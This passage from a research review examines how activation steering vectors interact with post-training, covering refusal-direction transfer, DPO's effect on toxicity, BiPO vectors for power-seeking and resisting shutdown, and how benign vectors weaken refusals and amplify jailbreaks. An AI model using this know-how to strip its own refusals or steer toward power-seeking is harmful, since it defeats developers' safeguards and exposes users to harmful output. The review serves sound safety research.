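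| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Added, harmless prompts | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| | Removed, harmful prompts | 85 | 4 | 13 |

The base model's direction has almost no effect on Llama Instruct and Gemma. Adding the Llama base direction to the Llama base model raises refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, but adding it to Llama Instruct raises them by only 8 points. Llama Instruct's own direction raises them by 100 points. An experimenter who built a new vector for each model would therefore conclude that post-training made refusal easier to steer, while one who reused the base vector would conclude that post-training made it harder.

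Du and colleagues state that the base directions also failed on Qwen and Gemma, but their figures for Qwen are more mixed. Removing the base direction cuts Qwen's refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 13%, most of the reduction achieved by removing the model's own direction. Qwen is by far the smallest model in the table, but one case isn't enough to link the difference to size.

For Llama, the vectors from the base and Instruct models also have a very low cosine similarity. This may be partly due to the method, because Du and colleagues chose the best-performing layer and token position for each model. All three Llama vectors come from layer 11, but the base model's vector comes from the fourth-last token, the Tülu model's from the second-last and the Instruct model's from the last. The base model also received its prompts in a different format. Differences in layer or token position cannot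 explain the failure on Gemma, where both vectors come from the last token at layer 23.

The Tülu row is odd because adding the base direction works there. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning left the model prone to refuse and that DPO then reduced this tendency in Llama Instruct. But the Allen Institute for AI trained the Tülu model from the same base model with its own data, while Meta trained Llama Instruct, so the Tülu model isn't an earlier stage of Llama Instruct. The difference between 85% and 8% could come from the training data as easily as from DPO.

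For transfer from the chat model to the base model, Du and colleagues rely on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, which found that a chat model's refusal direction also steers its base model. So the chat model's direction can't be wholly new. The base model may already have a direction that produces refusals, but harmful prompts don't push its activations far along it, and Llama's base model refuses only 21% of harmful prompts. A difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts would then mostly capture other things, such as the topic. After post-training, harmful prompts would push activations along the refusal direction, so the same method would find it. This explanation fits the one-way transfer, but it doesn't easily explain why the base vector makes the base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts.

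### When reusing a vector makes sense

Whether a vector still works after post-training depends on the behaviour, so a successful transfer for truthfulness doesn't imply that a refusal vector will transfer too. The safe choice is to build a new vector from the model that will be steered. This is usually quick, since Panickssery and colleagues built a CAA vector in less than five minutes on one GPU. Reusing an existing vector matters more in experiments that test whether training changed the model's response.

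Vectors may transfer better between two chat models with a common base than from the base model to a chat model. Adding the Tülu model's refusal direction to Llama Instruct made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts, and removing that direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%. Removing Llama Instruct's own direction cut them to 1%, while removing the base model's direction had a much smaller effect than either. Apparently, two developers can use different data to train the same base model to refuse and still end up with related directions.

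The examples used to build a vector may transfer less well between models. *Genesis Steering* (2026) describes vectors built from the examples that most resembled the post-training data of Tülu 3 8B. On that model, they steered slightly better than vectors built from random examples, by 0.014. The 95% interval (−0.001 to 0.029) includes zero, and scores were already close to the maximum of 1. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, vectors built from the same selected examples did worse than those built from random ones, by between 0.06 and 0.45.

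### What DPO does to toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) isolated preference training by applying DPO to a base model, GPT-2 medium, without supervised fine-tuning first. They trained it on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then examined how its internals had changed.

Their account depends on how a layer's neurons write to the residual stream. Each neuron has a fixed value vector, v, and a key vector, k. Leaving out minor terms, the neurons in a layer together add

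m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Here x is the incoming activation and σ is a function that stays near zero unless its input is clearly positive. A value vector is in effect a steering vector built into the model, and m is its coefficient. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that promote toxic words, and DPO barely changed them. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO.

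Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, x, which moved activations away from the regions where the toxic neurons fire. The toxic vectors were still there, but the model used them less. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven neurons, out of about 98,000, by ten. DPO had reduced average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208, and multiplying the keys brought it back to 0.458.

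Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later showed that this explanation was incomplete. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activity after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

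DPO instead adjusted nearly all neurons slightly. A little over half of them wrote less in the toxic direction after training and the rest wrote more, leaving a small net reduction. Neurons pointing towards toxicity tended to fire less, and those pointing away from it tended to fire more. Changing all the neurons that contributed to the reduction matched or beat DPO on GPT-2 and Mistral, and reproduced about 85% of its effect on Llama and 94% on Gemma.

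The correction barely changes the value vectors, which are the part most relevant to steering. In all four models, their cosine similarity before and after DPO was 0.99. If later layers still respond to the toxic direction as before, a toxicity vector from before DPO should keep working afterwards. The experiment with the seven keys also suggests this, although it changed weights rather than adding a vector. It also covers only one narrow behaviour in models that continue text, and refusal in a chat model may be different.

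The consistent shift that Lee and colleagues found also suggests that DPO acts like steering built into the weights. Similarly, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that adding fitted steering vectors to a base image model recovers most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This result does not show whether the same holds for language models after full post-training.

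### Which stage of training matters?

The biggest internal change may come before preference training begins. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, on the four public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.79 in the base model to 0.95 after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed flat through DPO and reinforcement learning. This pattern doesn't necessarily hold for what a vector can steer.

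Michael Clark's *AntiPaSTO* measures steering itself at each training stage of OLMo 3 7B. Rather than adding a vector, Clark trains a small adapter that rotates and rescales the main directions in the model's weight matrices, with a coefficient of +1 or −1 to choose between more and less honesty. These results may not carry over to ordinary vectors, because ordinary activation addition scored below 1 on seven of the eight models for which he reports it.

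The test uses moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers. Its main score, Steering F1, runs from 0 to 100. The score rises when steering flips answers to honesty questions in the intended direction. It falls when steering flips them in the wrong direction or changes answers to control questions, such as which colour is the model's favourite. OLMo 3 has an Instruct branch, trained for chat and safety, and a Think branch, trained to reason at length.

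| Checkpoint | Steering F1 | Honesty answers flipped (%) | Control answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Instruct branch, after SFT | 1.8 | 5.3 | 24.1 |
| Instruct branch, after DPO | 0.6 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Instruct branch, final | 0.3 | 2.5 | 20.6 |
| Think branch, after SFT | 4.2 | 9.6 | 12.3 |
| Think branch, after DPO | 1.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Think branch, final | 6.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 |

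Clark's results are too noisy to support his conclusion that safety training reduces steerability and reasoning training preserves it. He reports a typical standard deviation of 5 to 7 points across random seeds but gives none for the OLMo checkpoints. If the same figure applies to them, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 to 10 points. The largest gap in the table, between the base model and the final Think model, is 6.4 points.

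That calculation may be too strict, because scores near zero probably vary less. When Clark disabled parts of his method on another model, Gemma 3 1B, versions that averaged 1.0, 1.8 and 5.2 had standard deviations of 0.5, 1.7 and 3.8. With spreads of that size, the fall from 1.8 to 0.3 along the Instruct branch is less than one standard deviation of the difference. The rise from 1.2 to 6.4 at the end of the Think branch is about 1.4 standard deviations, short of the two or so that researchers usually want. The score falls at the DPO stage in both branches, but that would happen by chance one time in four.

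Another problem is that, in the raw percentages, the adapter flipped a larger share of control answers than of honesty answers at every checkpoint, so there was little targeted steering to gain or lose. The base model's zero may only mean that it couldn't follow the question format, as Clark himself suggests.

He explains the pattern by proposing that safety training adds filters near the output that detect and block an imposed persona. The experiment doesn't test whether these filters exist. The explanation also seems to conflict with another claim in the paper, that internal steering works where prompting fails because it acts before those filters. If steering bypasses the filters, they shouldn't make the model harder to steer.

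A simpler possibility is that later training makes the model more confident in its answers. Steering could then shift the log-odds of "yes" as much as before but flip fewer answers, because each answer starts further from the point where it would change. Comparing the average shift in log-odds at each checkpoint, over several seeds, would show whether the model responds less to steering or is only more certain.

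## Does steering add to what training has done, repeat it or conflict with it?

Steering can add to what training has done, repeat it or conflict with it, sometimes within one experiment. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 on seven behaviours and then steered them, the vectors kept their full effect on two behaviours and lost more than half of it on a third. On the other four, they had no effect or a negative one. That experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what happens after preference training. The evidence on preference training is less direct, and most of it concerns whether the training itself works like a steering vector.

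### Steering on top of further fine-tuning

For each behaviour, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 2 7B Chat to pick the answer letter that shows the behaviour and another to pick the opposite letter. They trained both on the multiple-choice questions they had used to build the steering vector. They then steered each copy at layer 13 and had GPT-4 rate 50 written answers from 0 to 10.

This design covers all four cells. The table shows results for the copies trained towards each behaviour, with the vector's coefficient set to +1. The interactions follow from the published averages.

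| Behaviour | Neither | Fine-tuning only | Vector only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 3.50 | 4.38 | 6.16 | −0.07 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 5.12 | 3.84 | 5.80 | +0.12 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 6.49 | 4.70 | 7.28 | −1.09 |
| AI coordination | 0.26 | 3.66 | 0.94 | 3.42 | −0.92 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 8.86 | 5.66 | 8.80 | −0.97 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.62 | 4.42 | −0.92 |
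| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.26 | 0.00 | −0.68 |

(Despite its name, a high score for survival instinct means that the model accepts being shut down.)

The myopic reward vector is the clearest example of steering that adds its full effect to that of fine-tuning. It raises the score by 2.73 points on the original chat model and by 2.66 on the fine-tuned copy. The hallucination vector also keeps its effect, with gains of 0.56 and 0.68 respectively.

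On corrigibility, the vector's gain shrinks from 1.88 on the original model to 0.79 on the fine-tuned one, so the vector partly repeats what fine-tuning has done. The combination still gets the highest score. A score of 7.28 leaves room below the maximum of 10, so a ceiling isn't the obvious reason for the smaller gain. The vector also adds less after fine-tuning in the multiple-choice version of the test. It raises the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.64 to 0.91 on the original model but only from 0.93 to 0.95 on the fine-tuned one, so the gain in log-odds falls from about 1.74 to 0.36. The same behaviour showed almost no redundancy in log-odds when a system prompt replaced fine-tuning, though the earlier warning about log-odds of averages applies here too.

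The vector lowers the fine-tuned model's score by 0.24 for AI coordination and 0.06 for survival instinct. That counts as conflict under the earlier definitions, but the differences are too small to take seriously. The table has no error bars. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is about 0.4 for each average of 50 ratings and about 0.85 for an interaction calculated from four independent averages. Using the same prompts in every cell probably reduces the interaction's error, but an interaction near −1 is still only suggestive.

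Refusal shows the largest reversal. Adding the refusal vector to the copy trained to refuse lowers its score from 5.34 to 4.42, which is below the original chat model's 4.62. Subtracting the vector gives a score of 5.42. Adding the vector may overshoot if fine-tuning has already moved activations far along the refusal direction. Steering to a chosen position, as Ogasawara and colleagues do, would be a good test of this. But the vector has no effect on the original model's written refusals, so it may be a poor vector for open-ended answers.

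The sycophancy row provides little evidence about stacking because the fine-tuning failed. The copy trained to be sycophantic chose the sycophantic letter on 44% of test questions, less often than if it had guessed, and its written answers scored 0.00.

### Training one way and steering the other

The copies trained against each behaviour are more relevant to safety, because someone may later steer a model back towards a behaviour that its developer trained out. Here is how the vector changed written answers from those copies and from the original model.

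| Behaviour | Original model, without → with vector | Trained against it, without → with vector |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 1.65 → 4.38 | 0.92 → 6.00 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 → 4.70 | 1.60 → 2.92 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 → 1.26 | 0.58 → 1.58 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 → 3.84 | 3.96 → 4.22 |
| Refusal | 4.62 → 4.62 | 4.34 → 4.34 |
| AI coordination | 0.26 → 0.94 | 0.20 → 0.12 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 → 5.66 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

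Training against myopic reward did not protect the model from the vector. When steered, the trained copy scores 6.00 on its written answers, higher than the steered original. But on the multiple-choice test, steering raises its probability of choosing the short-sighted letter only from 0.00 to 0.01. Fine-tuning had almost completely fixed the choice of letter, while steering could still change the disposition behind the written answers. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering generalises better than fine-tuning because it uses representations the model already has, and this result fits their explanation well.

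Survival instinct behaves in the opposite way. The written answers average exactly 0.00 whether the vector is added, subtracted or left out, which means that all 50 received the lowest possible rating. A floor effect could hide a change in these answers, but it can't explain the multiple-choice result. There, the vector raises the original model's probability from 0.34 to 0.62, while the fine-tuned copy's goes from 0.35 to 0.34. The copy would also produce these figures if it had learned to answer every question with the same letter. In that case, the fine-tuning damaged the model more than it taught it to resist shutdown.

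Training against hallucination cut the probability of the fabricated option from 0.81 to 0.32, but the hallucination score for written answers got slightly worse, rising from 3.28 to 3.96. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model lowered the score to 3.02. Subtracting it from the original model gave the lowest score, 2.60, so a user who wanted fewer hallucinations would have done best to skip the fine-tuning.

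Better fine-tuning might change many of these results. Panickssery and colleagues made one pass through the data and didn't tune the learning rate or the number of passes. They accept that a better-optimised version would probably leave less for the vector to add. They report accuracy above 90% on most test sets, but only six of the 14 fine-tuned copies in their table exceed 90%. The experiment adds the vector to a model that had RLHF followed by narrow supervised training. Every condition includes RLHF, so the experiment doesn't measure how RLHF itself interacts with the vector.

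### The argument that DPO is a form of steering

If preference training moved every activation in the same direction, its interaction with steering would be easy to predict. A vector in that direction would push activations further the same way, the opposite vector would undo the training, and a perpendicular vector would do something new. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) give a simple mathematical argument that DPO comes close to moving every activation in the same direction, and they credit the argument to a 2025 paper by Raina and colleagues.

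Take the final hidden state h, which is the activation the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Every token y in the vocabulary has a fixed output vector e(y), and the token's raw score is h·e(y). The model turns raw scores into probabilities with

π(y) = exp(h·e(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(h·e) over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives log π(y) = h·e(y) − log Z. Now compare a preferred token y⁺ with a rejected token y⁻ after the same prompt. Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

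log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = h·v, where v = e(y⁺) − e(y⁻)

The gap between the two log-probabilities is therefore linear in h. Suppose the preferred token has a raw score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 3. The gap is −1, and the preferred token is about 0.37 times as likely as the rejected one. Adding a·v to the hidden state raises the gap by a·|v|². If |v|² is 4 and a is 0.5, the gap rises by 2 to +1, and the preferred token becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one.

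DPO widens this gap compared with a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. For one pair of tokens the loss is

−log σ(β(h·v − g))

where g is the reference model's gap, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its gradient with respect to h is

−β σ(−β(h·v − g)) v

The factor multiplying v changes from prompt to prompt and shrinks as the gap widens, but the direction is always v, so the hidden state has to move along v to lower the loss. This gives the approximation h′ ≈ h + a·d, where d is a fixed direction. Activation steering uses the same equation.

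One weak point of the approximation is that the identity is exact only at the first token where the preferred and rejected answers differ. For example, "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" have the same hidden state up to "I". After "can" or "can't", each answer has its own context, hidden state and Z, so nothing cancels.

The direction v also depends on which two tokens are compared. A preference dataset contains thousands of different pairs, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that their directions match. Jafari and colleagues state that using a single d for all examples relies on an additional local approximation, not on the identity.

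Another difficulty is that DPO changes weights rather than editing hidden states directly, and each weight affects the hidden states of many prompts. A small training step on one pair moves h partly along v, but usually in other directions too. The argument also applies to the final hidden state, while experimenters normally steer at a middle layer, and later layers then transform the added vector.

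Whether a single direction describes preference training is an empirical question. The toxicity experiments of Lee and colleagues give some support, since DPO produced a consistent shift in the residual stream. Jafari and colleagues found more mixed evidence. They used DPO to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which changes how attention layers pass information between tokens. For each of 150 concepts, they measured the average shift it produced in the activations and its cosine similarity to a CAA vector for the same concept, then averaged the similarities over six models. The match was closest for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and weaker for changes that depend on the surrounding text, such as how an argument is framed. A low similarity shows only that the shift differs from CAA's vector, and some other fixed direction might still fit it.

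### How much of preference training can one vector reproduce?

A more direct test is to build a vector from preference data and measure how far it lowers the loss that preference training minimises. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used UltraFeedback, a general dataset of chosen and rejected answers, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. For one pair of answers, the SimPO loss is

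−log σ(β(p₊ − p₋) − γ)

where p₊ and p₋ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and the rejected answer. The constant γ sets how large a lead the chosen answer should have.

The researchers recorded the layer 12 activation at the last token of each answer in 1,000 pairs, then subtracted the mean for rejected answers from the mean for chosen ones. They added the result at every token, with coefficients from 0.1 to 2. In a second version, they computed the same difference in the features of a sparse autoencoder and converted it back into an activation vector. The table gives the best loss for each method (lower is better) and the share of full fine-tuning's improvement it achieved, calculated from those losses.

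| Method | Preference loss | Share of full fine-tuning's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.99 | 0% |
| Ordinary vector | 5.64 | 28% |
| Vector built from sparse features | 5.39 | 33% |
| Trained adapter | 2.58 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 100% |

The adapter also acts at layer 12 alone, and the model's weights stay frozen. It computes from the current activation which sparse features to strengthen or weaken, and by how much, so the vector it adds changes from token to token. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that a fixed vector has too little capacity for general preferences. The same vector has to serve both a coding question and a request for condolences, even though good answers to the two differ.

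That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The ordinary vector's loss is almost the same at every strength, from 5.69 at a coefficient of 0.1 to 5.64 at 2. The unsteered model's loss is given as 6.99, but that figure comes from the main benchmark comparison. If it is the right starting point, one twentieth of the maximum strength produces 96% of the improvement, which would be very odd for a vector whose effect grows with its coefficient. A difference between the two evaluation set-ups could explain the drop from 6.99 to 5.69. If the unsteered loss in the steering set-up was about 5.7, the ordinary vector did almost nothing and the sparse-feature vector improved the loss by only about 0.3.

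With the paper's settings (β = 10 and γ = 5), a model that gives both answers the same log-probability per token has a loss of log(1 + e⁵), or about 5.01. The average loss is above this level with either fixed vector and well below it with the trained adapter.

The fixed vectors may also have been poor. Ferrao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers using the last-token activations at layer 12. It was right 54.75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the activations at that position barely separate the two groups, the difference between their means is mostly noise. The researchers read the low accuracy as a reason to prefer a nonlinear adapter, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the difference in means gives the best fixed vector. A fair test of capacity would optimise a fixed vector on the same loss as the adapter.

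### A lower preference loss can mean a worse model

The adapter's 92% refers only to the loss. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's written answers with those of a reference system, the adapter lowered the 2B model's win rate from 8.48% to 0.98% and that of the 9B version of Gemma 2 from 34.71% to 0.20%. Some answers produced with the adapter ran words together. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the 2B model's accuracy fell from 53% to 7% with the adapter and to 4% with full fine-tuning. The 9B model scored zero with the adapter, while a publicly released SimPO model scored 78%.

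Ferrao and colleagues suspect that SimPO is partly responsible because it doesn't explicitly penalize moving far from the original model. By contrast, Jafari and colleagues trained the *MetaSteer* adapter with DPO, whose reference model discourages large departures, and the adapter's MMLU scores stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores. On AxBench, which combines ratings for expressing a concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, *MetaSteer* scored 1.55 out of 2 on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.51 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1.32 and 1.05 for prompting. But the two adapters also differ in their training data and in which parts of the model they change, so the comparison can't show that the reference model made the difference.

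The Gemma adapter seems to have relied more on its changes to sparse features for style than on its changes to those for alignment. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions, picking out those about style, such as punctuation and list formatting, and those about alignment, such as honesty and safety. On the 2B model, switching off the adapter's changes to style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. On the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes. The sorting agreed only moderately with a human's labels in three of four checks, but sorting errors can't easily explain the large gap on the 2B model.

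If preference training on a dataset like UltraFeedback mainly changes formatting, steering with an honesty vector would repeat little of what training did. Steering toward longer answers or more bullet points would be much more likely to be redundant. However, an adapter that badly degrades the text is imperfect evidence about ordinary preference training, and a full fine-tune may reach a similar loss in a different way.

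### Learning the vector from preferences

Researchers can also keep the single fixed vector and train it directly. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* with bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which amounts to running DPO with the model's weights frozen and training only the steering vector.

Cao and colleagues started from a failure of CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat. CAA assumes that the activation at an answer letter represents the behaviour described by that option. They forced the model to choose the option of secretly keeping buried gold and added CAA's wealth-seeking vector, but the text it then generated advised against keeping the gold. The activation at the letter evidently didn't represent an intention to act on that choice, so a vector built from such activations may miss the behaviour.

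BiPO uses complete written answers instead. Each training example has a question, an answer r⁺ that shows the target behaviour and an answer r⁻ that shows the opposite. For a vector v, define

G(v) = log[π(r⁺ with v) / π(r⁺)] − log[π(r⁻ with v) / π(r⁻)]

G(v) measures how much adding v favours the target answer over its opposite, compared with the unsteered model. The unsteered model takes the place of DPO's reference model. BiPO then minimises

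−log σ(s·β·G(s·v))

where s is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each batch. When s is +1, training adjusts v so that adding it favours the target answer. When s is −1, training adjusts v so that subtracting it favours the opposite answer. The vector starts at zero and changes a little after each batch. Without the random sign, nothing would ensure that the reversed vector produces the opposite behaviour.

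On Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-4 rated the written answers from 1 to 4 for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Accepting changes that make it less helpful, harmless and honest | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

Cao and colleagues report that BiPO vectors gave a wider range of control than CAA on these behaviours and on survival instinct. CAA had little effect on TruthfulQA and hallucination, while the BiPO vector worked in both directions. Steering had little effect on general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy between 45.4% and 46.0% across four vectors and both signs, compared with 45.9% without steering. They also tested vectors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests, and sums of two vectors, such as wealth-seeking and power-seeking.

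The vectors learned on Llama 2 7B Chat also worked after further training. They steered Llama2-Chinese-7B-Chat, a version fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, even when the prompts were in Chinese. They also steered Vicuna 7B, another model fine-tuned from Llama 2. The refusal direction transferred from Tülu to Llama Instruct in a similar way.

BiPO shows that a preference objective can produce a good fixed vector for a narrow behaviour. Cao and colleagues trained a separate vector for each behaviour, so their results don't show that a fixed vector can capture general preferences. Ferrao and colleagues extend their argument about capacity to BiPO, but they didn't run BiPO on UltraFeedback, and their comparison includes no optimised vector of this kind. The only favourable result for broader training is still the one for image models in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation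 Steering*.

The language-model experiments also compare vectors with preference training but don't combine them. Ferrao and colleagues could have tested the combination by adding their fixed vector to the fully fine-tuned Gemma. If preference training had already produced the same shift as the vector, adding the vector should lower the loss very little.

### Adding a vector while the model trains

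Steering that repeats an effect of training can be useful. Suppose a developer has to fine-tune on data that would also make the model more sycophantic. If the developer adds a sycophancy vector during training, the vector supplies the trait, so training needs to change the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the vector afterwards. Chen and colleagues applied this preventative approach in 2025 with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits.

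A simplified calculation shows why it could work. Suppose the model gives a sycophantic answer a probability of 0.20 and the training data contain that answer. Supervised training pushes up the answer's log-odds with a force proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.80 here. A vector that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability to 0.65 and reduces the force to 0.35. If training continues until the probability reaches 0.95 with the vector in place, removing the vector leaves it at 0.72. A vector that adds 4 would leave it at 0.26, close to the original 0.20.

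The calculation assumes that the vector has the same effect at the end of training as at the start. Fine-tuning Llama 2 cut the corrigibility vector's effect on written answers from 1.88 points to 0.79. If the same happened here, removing the vector would reduce sycophancy by less than the calculation predicts, leaving more of it in the weights.

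## Can a harmless vector weaken safety training, and can the damage be repaired?

A steering vector built for a harmless purpose, such as tidier formatting, can make a safety-trained chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Some vectors weaken refusals much more than others, and some strengthen them. In the most successful repair tested so far, researchers learned which component of each vector to remove. Removing it brought harmful answers back to roughly the unsteered rate and kept most of the vector's intended effect. All of these experiments used open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

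### How much refusal is lost

Researchers usually measure damage to safety training by the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. They test both plain requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested CAA vectors for behaviours with no explicit link to refusal on six chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 points on plain requests, but often raised it by more than 30 when the requests used simple jailbreaks.

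A vector's name doesn't reliably predict its effect on safety. Sycophancy and openness vectors generally raised the rate, plausibly because both make a model more accommodating. Vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it, although a developer would be unlikely to choose the second to make a model safer.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors that a developer might want on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One vector makes the model more helpful, and the other makes it answer in JSON. The helpfulness vector cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of Llama 2's answers that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%. But on plain harmful requests, the helpfulness vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama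 2's from 0% to 11.5%.

The helpfulness result is less surprising than it sounds, because Xiong and colleagues built that vector by finding the direction that separates refusing from complying and reversing its sign. The JSON vector is the better example of a harmless aim. Xiong and colleagues applied it with a position-setting formula like the one that worked well for Ogasawara and colleagues, so adjusting the push to each activation doesn't by itself protect refusals.

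Xiong and colleagues describe steering as a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks, but some of their figures fit simple addition. The attack success rate on Llama 2 was 0% with neither intervention, 11.5% with the JSON vector, 77% with an automated jailbreak and 88.75% with both. The combined rate is 0.25 points above the sum of the two separate effects, 88.5%. The 100% limit may hide some of the combined effect, since the jailbreak alone leaves only 23 points for steering to add. In the six-model survey, steering's larger effects under jailbreaks than on plain requests look more like multiplication, but a floor effect on plain requests could explain them.

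### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between the steering vector v and the refusal direction r, which post-training can change considerably. If r has length one, adding a·v moves an activation along r by

a(v·r) = a|v| cos(v, r)

A negative cosine means that the vector pushes away from refusal. Even a small overlap can do a lot of damage when a jailbreak has already brought the model close to answering. For example, an invented model might refuse whenever an activation's position along r is above 5. A plain harmful request puts the activation at 8, and a jailbreak version of it puts the activation at 5.5. A vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.1 moves both down by 1, so the model still refuses the plain request, now at 7, but answers the jailbreak, now at 4.5.

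Overlap with r correlated strongly with damage in five of the six models. For each vector, Li and colleagues compared its cosine with r to the slope of the attack success rate as the coefficient increased. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in those five models, but 0.15 in the 3-billion-parameter one. These figures come from the jailbreak with the clearest effect, and the published p-value for the smallest model implies only about nine vectors per model. The overlap also predicted errors on harmless requests, with the Qwen models refusing more of them when a vector pointed towards r and fewer when it pointed away.

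The evidence that larger models are more sensitive to overlap is weaker. The fitted slope steepens from −125 for Qwen 7B to −193 for Qwen 32B, but the slopes for the three 7B models alone range from −37 to −125. A vector's push along r also depends on its length, which the cosine doesn't measure, so longer vectors could produce steeper slopes without a change in sensitivity.

To test the cause directly, Li and colleagues removed the overlap from each vector before adding it:

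v′ = v − (r·v)r

Removing the overlap reduced the average change in attack success rate by only 15% to 25% on the five larger models. For Qwen 14B under one jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap is therefore part of the cause, but most of the damage must come from something else.

Most likely, vectors that overlap with r also overlap with other directions that affect refusal. This would explain why the cosine with r predicts the damage well even though removing r repairs little of it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found several independent refusal directions. They also suggest that later layers may recreate the removed component.

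Reversing a vector gives another test, because −v should push towards refusal if v pushes away from it. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found roughly this pattern on two Qwen models. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, several jailbreaks worked better with steering in either direction. Steering may also disrupt the model more generally, but the figures are averages over three vectors, and Llama's unsteered rate is only 1.5%. One vector might do damage when added and another when subtracted, and the average would then rise in both directions because a rate that starts near zero can't fall far enough to cancel either increase.

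### The first tokens of the answer

A push away from refusal probably matters most at the start of an answer, because each token a chat model writes depends on those before it. A model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Steering can make a compliant or JSON-style opening more likely, and the model then tends to continue from that opening instead.

To look for this effect, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful answers written by another model. At each token, they compared the steered model's predictions with the original's using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The gap was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

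That pattern fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the early tokens cause the harmful answers. Both models' predictions were conditioned on an answer that had already begun to comply, so they would tend to be similar for later tokens anyway. A more direct test would steer only the first few tokens in one run and only the later tokens in another, then compare the attack success rates.

Xiong and colleagues also plotted activations for harmful and harmless requests in two dimensions. Steering with the helpfulness vector moved 60.8% of the harmful points across a boundary into the harmless region, and steering with the JSON vector moved 58.2%. These shares are similar, but the helpfulness vector weakened refusals much more, so the share of points that cross the boundary isn't a good measure of the damage. The plotting method, t-SNE, also distorts distances, and a boundary in the plot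 may not match one that the model uses.

### Side effects beyond refusal

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of side effects. It covers five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One method is CAA. PCA and LAT also add vectors but find them differently than CAA does. DIM and ACE use a difference in means to find a direction, then remove or reset each activation's component along it.

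They scored the models on 17 datasets, which they grouped into seven perspectives:

| Perspective | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Answers to harmful requests |
| Bias | Stereotypes and agreement with toxic statements |
| Hallucination | Contradicting a supplied text, inventing facts |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, brand bias, claiming human traits, prolonging conversations |
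| Reasoning | Simple and expert-level questions |
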